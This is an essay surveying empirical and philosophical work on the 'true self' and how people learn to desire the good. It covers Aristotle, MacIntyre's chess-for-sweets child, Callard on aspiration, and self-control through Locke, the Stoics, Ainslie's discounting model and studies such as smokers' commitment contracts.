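Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of four bad changes and 1.46 of four neutral ones. The difference was clear but smaller than in the original study, while the political effect was much larger. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave an average true-self rating of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic. Conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63. One exception to the general pattern was a story about a boss, in which 233 participants attributed the bad change to his true self and only 180 of a slightly larger group did so for the good change.

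The question defined the surface self as what a person has learned from society or others, so anyone who thought that kindness could be both learned from others and truly one's own had no obvious answer to choose. When Lee and Feldman asked for separate ratings out of 100, good changes scored 68.4 for the true self and bad ones 54.9, but both scored about 47 for the surface self. Participants who thought a change was truer to someone didn't, on average, think that society had less to do with it.

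The tendency also appears outside the United States and among people who think poorly of others. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found it in samples from the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, with 551 participants in total after exclusions. Among 262 Americans whose misanthropy they also measured, the more misanthropic were more likely to predict that someone who had reformed would relapse. But even the most misanthropic rated moral improvements as truer to the person than moral decline (5.92 versus 4.10 on a nine-point scale).

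None of these stories said which desires the person endorsed. The third of the 2014 studies did. Participants read about a man called Mark who teaches others to resist a feeling that he has himself and openly struggles with. In one version he is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and is attracted to men. In the other he is a secular humanist who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Faraci and Shoemaker give the results:

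| Participants | Mark's belief about homosexuality | Only his feelings express his true self | Both his feelings and his belief do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Wrong | 57% | about 30% |
| Liberals | Acceptable | 38% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Wrong | about 26% | about 42% |
| Conservatives | Acceptable | 68% | about 20% |

In both versions, Mark sides with his belief. If people assigned endorsed attitudes to the true self, they would have treated the two versions alike. Instead, both groups were more willing to leave his belief out of his true self when they disagreed with it.

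Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, tested a case modelled loosely on Huck. Each of 54 students read one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, he believes he should favour his own race but sometimes feels drawn to racial equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop feeling this way. In the other, he believes in equality and wishes he could stop feeling drawn to discrimination. Students rated statements about Jim from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.07 for the statement that his true self drew him towards equality, and 5.63 for the same statement about discrimination. For the statement that he really valued equality, the average was 4.41, and for discrimination it was 6.63. The students thus leaned towards counting the good desire, but not the bad one, as one of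 Jim's values, although he rejected the desire in both stories.

In another of their experiments, 327 adults judged men who did something good or bad, such as giving a homeless man a jacket or smashing a car window, either deliberately or because emotion overwhelmed them. Participants thought a bad act reflected the man's true self less if it was impulsive (an average of 6.11 out of 9) than if it was deliberate (7.11). For good acts, impulsiveness made almost no difference. But when participants rated how much the man wanted to have the impulse, they gave lower ratings for impulsive acts, whether good or bad. So they didn't seem to be using "true self" to mean the desires a person wants to have.

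Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses three cases to argue that philosophers have misunderstood their own examples. In the classic case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed case, she has an aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug. People tend to assign the aversion to her true self even though she rejects it. In the neutral case, Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. Knobe reports that most people assign the unreflective desire to her true self. He gives no figures for these cases. But if he is right about the neutral case, then even when neither desire is morally better, most people do not share the philosophers' view that the reflective side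 is the true self.

Knobe's explanation is that people tend to see the essence of almost anything in what is good about it. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a nation with morally good laws in some regions and bad ones in others. Participants took the good laws to reflect what the nation really was.

Faraci and Shoemaker suggest instead that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when something outside that person's control could explain a bad action. Their study had 307 participants, some of whom read about Tom, a proud racist who spits on a black man who has fallen over. Tom's average blame score was 6.6 out of 7 if he had grown up learning to respect everyone, and 5.5 if he had grown up learning racism on an isolated island. Participants also thought the spitting expressed his true self less if he came from the island. In both versions the action was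 bad and Tom had embraced racism, so neither the badness of the action alone nor his endorsement can explain the difference.

These findings matter for Frankfurt because the unwilling addict was supposed to show that siding against a desire makes it less one's own. If readers accept this mainly because they think taking drugs is bad, the example gives his theory much less support. A better test would use desires that nobody considers good or bad. Knobe's neutral case suggests that the theory would not do well there as an account of what people ordinarily mean by the true self.

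But the findings don't show what endorsement is. A liberal and a conservative may disagree about Mark's true self, but Mark has told everyone which side he is on, and their politics don't affect whether he means it. A nation has no second-order volitions, so when people look for its essence they must be judging something other than endorsement. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fights his craving, while the willing addict would try to revive his if it faded. That difference remains whichever desire an observer assigns to the true self.

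## How does a person learn to desire the good?

A nurse who wants her patients to be comfortable, for their sake, was not born wanting this. She learned to, but it is hard to see what reason she could have had for learning. If she already cared about other people's comfort for its own sake, she had nothing to learn. If she didn't, she could only have had reasons of the wrong kind, such as pleasing her mother or earning a salary. Such reasons might get her to act as if she cared, but they don't seem able to make her care.

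The puzzle applies to anything a person comes to value. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Agnes Callard gives the example of people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can fully see what is good about it. Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025), in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, quote MacIntyre's complaint that on Frankfurt's account, a person can't have good reasons to care about something she doesn't yet care about. If all her reasons come from what she already cares about, a wholly new concern can only happen to her, as love for a newborn happens to a parent.

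### Aristotle on practice and upbringing

In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He considered the objection that someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, and replied with an example from grammar. A man can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone else told him what to say, but he is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a girl can do a just act because her father tells her to. To do it as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character".

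The girl can therefore start before she has the right motive. When she chooses just acts for their own sake, she desires the good. A firm character makes that desire secure because the desire no longer depends on her mood or on who is watching.

A person needs guidance because practice can also make people worse. Aristotle remarked that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, and that otherwise nobody would need a teacher. Nature doesn't determine which habits people form, either. Throwing a stone up ten thousand times won't train it to rise, but people can acquire good or bad habits. He concluded that the habits we form in youth make "all the difference".

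These habits include habits of feeling. Aristotle agreed with Plato that the right education teaches people to feel pleasure and pain at the right things. Suppose two men refuse a third glass of wine, one gladly and the other resentfully. Aristotle would take their different feelings as a sign that they have different characters.

In this part of the *Ethics*, Aristotle calls the resentful man self-indulgent. Later he recognises a type in between, the self-controlled person, who has strong desires to do what she thinks is wrong but overcomes them. The virtuous person has no such desires. Staysa (2023) argues in *Aristotle's Political Science and the Training in Pleasures and Pains* that being pleased with one's self-mastery doesn't amount to virtue, because there is still something in oneself to master. Müller adds in *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason* that a virtuous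 person has her desires because her reason prescribes them, so their agreement with her reason is no coincidence.

Frankfurt's account of free will does not distinguish a person who restrains a bad desire from one who no longer has it. A man's will can be free in Frankfurt's sense even if he often wants to hit his brother, as long as he can restrain himself whenever he wants to. Aristotle would say he still has to learn not to want to hit his brother.

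But virtue doesn't make every good act pleasant. Aristotle compared brave soldiers to boxers, who enjoy winning but not the blows they take. A brave soldier may find battle painful and dread dying without any desire to run away.

In Book 10, Aristotle explained why argument cannot replace this training. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, his word for what is admirable in an act itself. But he thought most people avoid bad acts because they fear punishment, not out of shame. Someone who would be ashamed to steal already sees something wrong with stealing besides the penalty. Most people, he wrote, have no idea what is noble because they have never tasted it. Habit has to prepare a person for argument, as a farmer prepares soil for seed.

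Aristotle doubted that families could do this without the support of law. A father's command lacks the force to compel, and people hate anyone who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but they don't resent a law in the same way. Laws and customs also make a temperate life easier, because people stop finding it painful once they are used to it. But he saw some advantages in the household, where children love their parents and are inclined to obey them. A parent can also suit the training to the child, much as a boxing instructor doesn't teach every pupil the same style. If a city neglected the matter, as he thought most did, people should help their own children and friends towards virtue.

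### Does the learner follow pleasure or pain?

Aristotle's account is incomplete. It is easy to see how repeated practice could make a girl reliably share her toys, and how a teacher could later explain why she should. Curzer (2002) points out in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* that it is harder to explain how she becomes able to recognise which acts are virtuous, and how she comes to want to do them for their own sake.

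The best-known explanation comes from Burnyeat's *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980), which uses Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". A child who knows that sharing is just has "the that", and she has "the because" when she understands why it is just. At first she has to take "the that" on trust from someone else. But if that person also guides her into sharing, she can come to enjoy it for what it is, and so discover that what she was told is true. In Burnyeat's view, a person has really learned that an act has value in itself only when they love it for that value and so take pleasure in doing it, which takes practice.

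This would solve the puzzle, since the girl can begin without the right kind of reason and find it in the activity. "The because" comes later, and Aristotle's lectures were meant to supply it. According to Burnyeat, the lectures were intended for people who already wanted and enjoyed virtuous action but needed to understand it better.

Staysa reports an objection by the philosophers Sarah Broadie and Marta Jimenez, who think Burnyeat has the order backwards. A just person enjoys sharing because it is just. If the girl doesn't value justice yet, she can't have that enjoyment, so it can't be what leads her to value justice.

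Curzer agrees, and adds that many virtuous acts aren't enjoyable even for virtuous people. A good father doesn't enjoy punishing his son, and an honest woman may find it painful to admit a serious fault. Learners will probably enjoy such acts even less. Someone who still feels too much fear won't enjoy standing his ground in battle, however often he does it.

Curzer argues that pain moves the learner instead. Suppose a boy stops stealing because his father punishes him. In time he internalises the punishment and feels ashamed of stealing even when nobody would catch him. Because he can now feel shame, someone can also teach him that other acts are wrong. He still gives in to temptation, but he regrets it, and his regret leads him to control himself. Finally he regrets having the tempting desires at all, and they begin to change. He is ready to learn why good acts are good only after this.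 Curzer admits that attributing these stages to Aristotle is somewhat speculative.

The texts support a position between these two readings. Aristotle wanted education to produce both delight and pain, and wrote in Book 10 that habit must prepare the student for "noble joy and noble hatred". Burnyeat is right that the process ends in enjoyment, since Aristotle treats enjoyment as a sign that someone has acquired a virtue. There is less evidence that learners acquire the virtue through enjoyment. Aristotle says that a temperate life will stop being painful once people are used to it, but as Curzer notes, this does not mean it will become pleasant.

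But the start of Curzer's path also has little support. Aristotle called punishment a kind of cure, and reported the view that a bad person, like a beast of burden, needs pain to correct him. But he never described anyone who came to love what is noble through fear of punishment. He contrasted people who obey fear with people who obey shame, and did not explain how someone could move from one group to the other.

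Curzer's account also seems to face the difficulty that he and others find in Burnyeat's. If a child can't enjoy the justice of an act before she values justice, it is unclear how she could be ashamed of an act before she sees it as shameful. Punishment alone might teach her only to avoid getting caught.

Both accounts become more plausible if feeling and valuing develop together, with help. A girl who gives a friend half her sweets may hate losing them and still like seeing her friend pleased. If her mother then tells her that her friend's pleasure is what is good about sharing, she has something to look for next time. Curzer considered a gradual version of Burnyeat's account and replied that sharing would have to be more pleasant than painful overall. It isn't clear why, since the girl only has to notice something in it that she likes. Shame could develop similarly. A father who makes his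 son return a stolen bicycle, and stay to hear how its owner got to work without it, gives him something to be ashamed of besides being caught. In both cases an adult draws the child's attention to something the child would not learn from a reward or punishment alone.

### The child who plays chess for sweets

MacIntyre describes a change of this kind in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*. He imagines teaching chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. He promises to play so that winning will be difficult but not impossible. The child accepts and plays to win.

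As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he or she has every reason to cheat if he or she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find other reasons in chess itself, such as the particular kind of analysis, imagination and competition it involves. The child will then want to play well by the standards of the game. Cheating would defeat that purpose, since a win by cheating involves none of these things.

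MacIntyre calls sweets an external good of chess. The child could get them in other ways, and chess provides them only because an adult happened to offer them. Adults play for external goods too, such as money and prestige. A good is internal to chess if people can get it only by playing chess or a game very like it. We can describe internal goods only by referring to such games, and MacIntyre thought that people need experience of playing to recognise them. This is why the adult couldn't tell the child at the start what was good about chess.

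Internal goods belong to what MacIntyre calls practices, which are complex, socially established cooperative activities partly defined by their standards of excellence. People achieve these goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they extend both their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Chess and architecture are practices in this sense, but noughts and crosses and bricklaying are not.

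The sweets get the child to play, but they don't supply the new reasons for playing. Whether they speed up or hinder the change is a question for experiments. MacIntyre thought that a learner also has to accept that other people are better judges. In his example, a beginner at baseball who won't accept that others know better than he does when to throw a fast ball will never learn to appreciate good pitching, let alone to pitch. Accepting their judgment resembles the trust that Burnyeat's learner places in whoever tells her what is just. The standards are open to criticism, but a beginner isn't yet in a position to criticise them.

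The child doesn't need a second-order desire for this to work. He or she never wanted to want to play chess, and may be surprised that the sweets no longer matter much. So a person can come to desire something good without first endorsing the desire, or even thinking about it.

Justice may be harder to learn than chess, though. Curzer objects to comparing virtuous acts with games because most people enjoy a game once they are good at it. A miser could become very skilled at giving money to the right causes and still hate parting with it.

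MacIntyre has a partial reply, because he thought that practices require virtues as well as skills. A player who can't be honest about why she lost won't improve, and one who is willing to cheat will miss the internal goods. But he accepted that great violinists can be vicious and great chess players mean-spirited, though they depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. So the child may learn to love chess and always play fairly without becoming any kinder to a younger brother.

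Bernacchio and Sinnicks draw on MacIntyre's later work to argue that people also learn something more general from practices. A wrestler who has to make his weight may learn that his desire for fast food needs to change. In doing so he learns to stand back from a desire and ask whether it is for something good, and he could ask the same about his other desires. Whether wrestlers do this outside wrestling is an empirical question. By this time MacIntyre had also decided that an account of the human good in terms of practices was inadequate without an account of human nature. The child can learn what good chess is from the standards of chess, but not how much of a life to spend on it.

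### Callard on aspiration

The child comes to love chess without trying to. Adults often try to acquire a value, which Callard calls aspiration. One of her examples contrasts two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without finding any value in music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to learn to value music for its own sake, and would reject a method that only improved her grade. She doesn't yet value music that way. She can't say, even to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get out of the class, and she has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

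Callard holds that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. Part of this reason appeals to Jane as she is now, and includes the grade and the chocolate. The other part is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. Jane knows that her present reason is defective, and may be embarrassed that grades matter to her so much.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that endorsement can't produce a new value, because people endorse things on the basis of values they already have. This counts against saying that Jane endorses a love of music and then sets about acquiring it. Suppose a woman realises that, given her feminist values, she ought to care about a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. She has changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she still doesn't care about the activism.

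It is also not obvious how acting on that judgment would help. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so the change isn't her own doing.

Callard argues that we should assess Jane's efforts by the values of the person she is trying to become. If Jane thinks she has understood a quartet because she can hum the tune, a music lover could see that she has more to learn, and Jane accepts that standard although she can't yet apply it. Her future values determine whether she is getting it right, but they don't have to cause what she does, because her present desires may cause all of it.

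Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. At first he wanted to stop the whole time. Then running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. In the end he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed. He thinks Jane has ordinary reasons too. She can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects value it and she wants to understand why.

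This seems to solve the puzzle. Jane doesn't have to see the value of music to have a reason to learn to see it, because she can trust people who do. Even if Callard is right that this is a special kind of reason, it still rests on Jane's partial grasp of the value. If Katsafanas is right, Jane may depend on other people even more than Callard says, since their love of music can be her reason for starting.

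*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, finds her aspirants strangely joyless because they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Many real beginners like something about the music they are trying to appreciate, if only a tune or the sound of a cello. They can follow up that pleasure, much as Burnyeat's learner does, and rely less on rewards such as chocolate.

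In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard said that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning about value and "you cannot learn what is not the case". So anyone whose aspiration succeeds desires something good. But this doesn't help people know whether they are aspiring. A recruit to a cruel sect may study, imitate his elders and struggle with his own reluctance just as Jane does. On Callard's view he is not aspiring, but he couldn't tell this from his own efforts. It is a further question whether values instilled this way could be his own.

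### Whether the need for others ends

For Aristotle, a person learning to be virtuous needs other people to tell her which acts are just and to get her to do them before she sees the point. If she becomes fully virtuous, she no longer needs this help, because she can judge for herself what to do and her character is firm.

But Aristotle didn't expect most people to get that far. He wanted laws for adults as well as children, because adults have to keep practising what they learned, and most of them respond to compulsion more than to argument. A man who pays his debts only because a court would make him has no desire for justice, so the law sustains only his behaviour. If someone has a real but weak desire for justice, the law may sustain that desire too, by keeping up the practice from which it grew.

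Even a fully just woman needs someone to be just to. Aristotle says we become just through our dealings with others, and the acts that produce a virtue also strengthen it. If she were stranded alone on an island, she might still want to treat people fairly, but she could no longer act on that desire.

The chess child needs an opponent who makes the game worth playing, and also the many earlier players who developed it. Once grown up, the child may not need anyone's company. A woman whose chess club closed years ago can play through old games by herself and love them as much as ever. But nobody could describe what she loves without mentioning a shared activity whose standards other people established. Her dependence on others is constitutive in a limited sense, because it is part of what the good is and not part of her ability to desire it. This doesn't hold for every good, since someone can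 want a stranger to be out of pain without referring to any practice.

Callard holds that other people can help an aspirant acquire a value but can't do the work for her. They instruct her, and she also relies on them to love the thing she is trying to love. If Jane's teacher knew a great deal about quartets but was bored by them, Jane would have less reason to think there was anything in them to value. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, against his parents' wishes, and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He already knew what he wanted, and his challenge was to resist other people rather than learn from them.

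Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants always have models to learn from, and that she doesn't seem to discuss anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. His own story about running doesn't mention a coach or a model, so perhaps people can learn to love some things without one. But he found plenty to like in running from the start, and he could tell for himself when it was becoming easier. Jane has less to guide her, and a teacher can hear what she is missing.

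Jane stops needing her teacher in this way once she can hear it for herself, though she may still have other values to learn. In the interview, Callard says that Aristotle thought aspiring belongs to the first part of life. After that, people should use their virtue to benefit others, and continuing to work on themselves would be self-indulgent. Socrates thought that the work never ends, because nobody gets close enough to virtue or wisdom to stop. Callard is inclined to a middle position, in which adults keep aspiring but it becomes less central to their lives. Socrates also thought that people learn by having others refute them, so on his view they always need someone to tell them where they are wrong.

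## How far can a person alone bring their desires into line with what they endorse?

Suppose a woman who smokes lives alone and has learned all she will ever learn from parents and teachers. She wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her. Other people may have taught her to endorse some of her desires over others, but several philosophers have thought that it could now be entirely up to her whether the desires she endorses move her.

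### Stopping to think

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI) that people usually act to relieve their most pressing unease, even when they can see a greater good. His example is a drunkard who knows he is losing his health and his money. Between drinking hours he resolves to stop. But at the usual time he misses his companions and his drink, and he goes back to the tavern to relieve his discomfort.

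Locke first held that the will follows whatever seems best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, his friend William Molyneux complained that on this view every sin was a fault of the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man for understanding no better. Locke later held that uneasiness determines the will, and he then had to explain how people could be to blame for acting on discomforts they didn't choose.

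Locke argued that in most cases the mind can suspend a desire. When the smoker feels a craving, she can hold off, consider what the cigarette would lead to, and weigh it against other things she wants before deciding. Locke called this power "the source of all liberty". His claim is plausible partly because it requires only a delay, which almost everyone has managed.

Locke admitted that a man on the rack can't turn his thoughts away from the pain, and that a violent passion can take over a person's thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also held that people can't put off deciding whether to continue what they are already doing. A smoker halfway through a cigarette, for example, has to will either to keep smoking or to stop.

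It is also unclear how suspension starts. If uneasiness moves people, then to suspend acting on her craving, the smoker must feel uneasy about acting hastily just when the craving is her most pressing uneasiness. Thinking may not be enough either, since the drunkard already agrees that his health matters far more than wine and still goes to the tavern.

Suspending a desire keeps it from moving a person but does not remove it. Locke thought people could also change their desires, because practice can alter the mind's tastes as it alters the palate's. He wrote that a man who doesn't care for bread or tobacco might try them for his health and come to enjoy them through use. He thought virtue worked in the same way, and that people could use new habits to correct the bad tastes they had picked up from fashion and education. This is close to Aristotle's training by practice, except that an adult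 trains himself.

### Withholding assent

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, made the larger claim that a person can use her reason to prevent an emotion. They denied that the soul has an irrational part and took passions to be errors of judgment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*. One of the Gifford Lectures, a series given at Scottish universities, explains that on the Stoic view a person can't help it if her situation appears bad to her, but the appearance becomes a judgment only when her reason assents to it, and she can refuse. Chrysippus, a leading Stoic, held that emotions consist of judgments, so on his view she won't have the emotion if she refuses.

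If we treat cravings in the same way, a cigarette may seem good to the smoker, but she doesn't want one until she agrees that it would be. By withholding her assent, she would prevent the desire from forming rather than just suspend it.

Epictetus, a Stoic who had once been a slave, thought that nobody could take away a person's freedom, because people have power over their own assent and desires. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Epictetus on one’s inner freedom that is immune to external coercion*, he argues that nobody can make you assent to a falsehood. Someone can stop you from walking, but he restrains only your body, as he might a stone. He can threaten to kill you, but this works only if you fear death, and despising death is also in your power. In *Discourses*, Epictetus has Zeus apologise to him for being unable to free his body, and give him the faculty of desire and aversion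 instead.

Nobody else can assent on the smoker's behalf, but that doesn't mean she can withhold assent whenever she wants to. Posidonius, a later Stoic, thought that Chrysippus had forgotten the irrational forces in the soul, according to another of the Gifford Lectures. Cravings seem to support Posidonius, because the smoker can be completely convinced that a cigarette would do her no good and still want one. A Stoic could reply that part of her must still be assenting, but the only evidence for this seems to be the craving itself.

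Withholding assent is also a skill. According to the Gifford lecture, most people assent automatically, and the Stoics gave them exercises for learning not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus* describes Epictetus demanding that his students examine how they use their impressions. So the Stoic claim allows that people may need others to learn this skill, and denies only that they still need anyone once trained.

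### Making a rule

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explained how a person could hold out alone without any special power of suspension or assent. He built his explanation on evidence that people discount delayed rewards according to a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, *k* is how steeply the person discounts, and *V* is how much the reward is worth to her now. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and she can have 60 now or 100 a day later. The 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 1), or 50, to her now, so she takes the 60.

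Ten days earlier she would have chosen the larger reward, which was then worth 100 / 12, or about 8.3, while the smaller one was worth 60 / 11, or about 5.5. On these numbers, her preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward is due. This fits Locke's drunkard, who makes his resolutions between drinking hours. If rewards simply lost half their value with each day of delay, she would prefer the 60 at any distance, so she would never resolve to wait for the 100.

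Now suppose she faces the same choice four times, three days apart, and treats the four as a single choice between always giving in and always holding out:

| When the smaller reward is due | Value now of giving in | Value now of holding out |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 3 days | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| In 9 days | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Total | 89.6 | 91.6 |

She holds out without help. Ainslie called such a policy a personal rule. It resembles the policies that Bratman thought could settle where a person stands, and the formula explains how a policy could also be strong enough to motivate her. But the margin is narrow. If she had grouped only three choices, the totals would have been 83.6 and 82.5, and she would have given in.

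The rule also has a loophole. She would do best by taking the 60 today and holding out the other three times, which is worth about 101.6 to her now. She resists only because she thinks that giving in today means giving in later. If she can tell herself that today is different because it is her birthday, she no longer has that reason to hold out. Assuming that holding out today would guarantee the rest, she will give in if she thinks the chance of keeping the rule afterwards is more than about one in six. Once she has broken the rule, she has less reason to trust herself, so less depends on the next choice.

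Ainslie also thought rules could become compulsive. Suppose a hundred choices, three days apart, seem to a person to depend on today's. Under the same formula, she would turn down 102 now for 100 tomorrow, which is a bad bargain however patient she is. A woman who never eats cake might refuse a slice at her daughter's wedding because she fears where it would lead. She would like to be moved by the occasion, but her rule prevents this, which takes her further from the will she wants.

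A rule can't settle which of her preferences she should protect, either. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, the philosophers Heath and Anderson (2009) mention a study of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once the pains began, and almost all of those went back to their original view within three months. Heath and Anderson remark that we might easily side with the preference the women had during labour, when they fully appreciated what pain relief was for. People usually endorse their long-standing preferences over their passing ones, but not always.

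### Resisting desires in everyday life

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, studied how often people succeed in resisting their desires. For a week, 205 adults carried devices that prompted them several times a day to report any desire they were having. They reported 7,827 desires, most of which caused no trouble. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17% of those they did.

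This is the best evidence here that people can control themselves unaided, since nobody was coaching or paying them to resist. But the researchers didn't choose which desires people resisted, and people may try mainly when they expect to succeed. Participants also weren't always alone, and the presence of other people, and whether those people were already indulging, affected what participants did.

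People who scored high on a general measure of self-control also reported having less conflict between their desires and their goals, and resisting their desires less. This fits Heath and Anderson's suspicion that what looks like willpower often comes from arranging one's life so as not to need it. They based this suspicion partly on experiments in which people who had just resisted one temptation were worse at resisting the next, but that evidence has since weakened. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found almost no such effect.

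Heath and Anderson also collected techniques that people use on themselves. Some change the desire, as when a man turns washing the dishes into a game and no longer minds doing it. Others work around the desire. A man who hates washing up might persuade himself that he ought to clean the oven, and then wash the dishes to avoid it. Heath and Anderson cite a study by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter in which people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had planned when and where to act. A person can do all of this alone, though most people probably get such ideas from someone else.

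### Smokers who bet on themselves

A commitment contract lets a person set a penalty for giving in to a desire. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A smoker who signed paid his own money into a bank account for six months and was then asked to take a urine test for nicotine. He got the money back if he passed, but if he failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave it to charity.

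The researchers randomly assigned smokers to three groups. The bank offered the contract to 781 smokers and gave 603 others pictures to carry around, such as one of a blackened lung. Everyone received leaflets on smoking, and the control group of 616 received nothing else. Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed the contract. The average client deposited about 550 pesos (11 dollars), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

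After a year, when no money was at stake, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find who agreed to take it. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group had quit, depending on how one counts the people who weren't tested. The rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among all smokers who had received the offer, including those who hadn't signed.

That is a large effect for an offer that most people turned down, and the contracts alone may not account for it. Only 29 account holders, under 4% of the people who received the offer, passed the test at six months. Even if none of them would have quit without a contract, they could account for only the lower end of the estimate. The researchers suggest that hearing about the contract may have encouraged some people who didn't sign. Chance may also have contributed.

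The contract did not work for most of the people who signed it, and 66% of them lost their money. Yet before they heard about the contract, 74% of the signers had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned it down.

The smokers who quit did not do so entirely alone, either. They chose to sign and risked their own money, but the bank held it and ran the test. The bank also usually sent an employee to collect a deposit each week, and Giné and colleagues think these visits may have put social pressure on clients. About 12% of smokers signed when the offer included the visits, and about 4% when it didn't. So few signed without the visits that the study can't show how much of the effect came from the money.

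The pictures were closer to a purely private aid. Almost everyone accepted one, but there was little evidence that they helped anyone quit, and a year later only 6% said they were actively using them. Giné and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, but such deadlines are binding only if someone else will enforce them.

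A urine test can show that someone has stopped smoking but not that they have stopped wanting to smoke. At six months, clients knew the test date up to four weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days. Like MacIntyre's child who plays chess for sweets, they had a reason to cheat. The surprise test is better evidence that they had quit, because nobody could prepare for it or gain by passing. But someone who passed it may have lost the craving or may have been fighting it every day. That difference matters for virtue in Aristotle's sense but not for free will in Frankfurt's.

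### Choosing a different personality

Psychologists have come closer to measuring changed desires by studying people who want to change their own personality traits, which are lasting tendencies to feel, think and act in certain ways. Someone who wants to become more outgoing may want to enjoy parties and look forward to them, as well as go to more of them.

In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2019) tracked 377 students for 15 weeks. The students chose traits to change and accepted small weekly challenges that the researchers had written, such as saying hello to a cashier. By their own ratings, students who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them didn't predict any such change. This is much what Aristotle would have expected. But the students decided how many challenges to complete, so those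 who completed the most may already have been changing.

A larger trial dealt with part of this problem. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, gave 1,523 adults a smartphone app that coached them for three months towards a change they had chosen. The researchers made some participants wait a month before starting, and those who started at once changed more during that month. Over the whole programme, people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and people who wanted less of one rated themselves 0.58 lower.

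People who have worked at changing for three months would probably like to think they have succeeded, so the researchers also asked friends, relatives and partners. These observers noticed smaller increases (0.35) and did not reliably notice the decreases, possibly because many people wanted to be less anxious, and a friend can more easily see someone talking at a party than see that she isn't worrying. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended, but by then everyone had used the app, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

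Both studies suggest that people can deliberately change more than single acts, but neither directly measured whether participants had come to want different things. A man who rates himself as more conscientious may now like having a tidy desk, or may just tidy it more often. The participants also didn't change alone. They chose their own goals, but the researchers supplied the challenges, and an app gave reminders and encouragement that a friend or therapist might otherwise have given.

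### The extended will

Most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, but can do it easily with pencil and paper. Heath and Anderson hold that the paper is then part of the system that does the calculating, and that something similar is true of the will. They call this the extended will. On this view, a self-controlled person has often moved much of the work of self-control from her head into her surroundings.

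A person can do some of this alone. A woman who wants to run before breakfast might put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker. One who wastes time online might delete her bookmarks, so that each visit takes a little more effort. Neither needs another person's help, though both use things that other people made.

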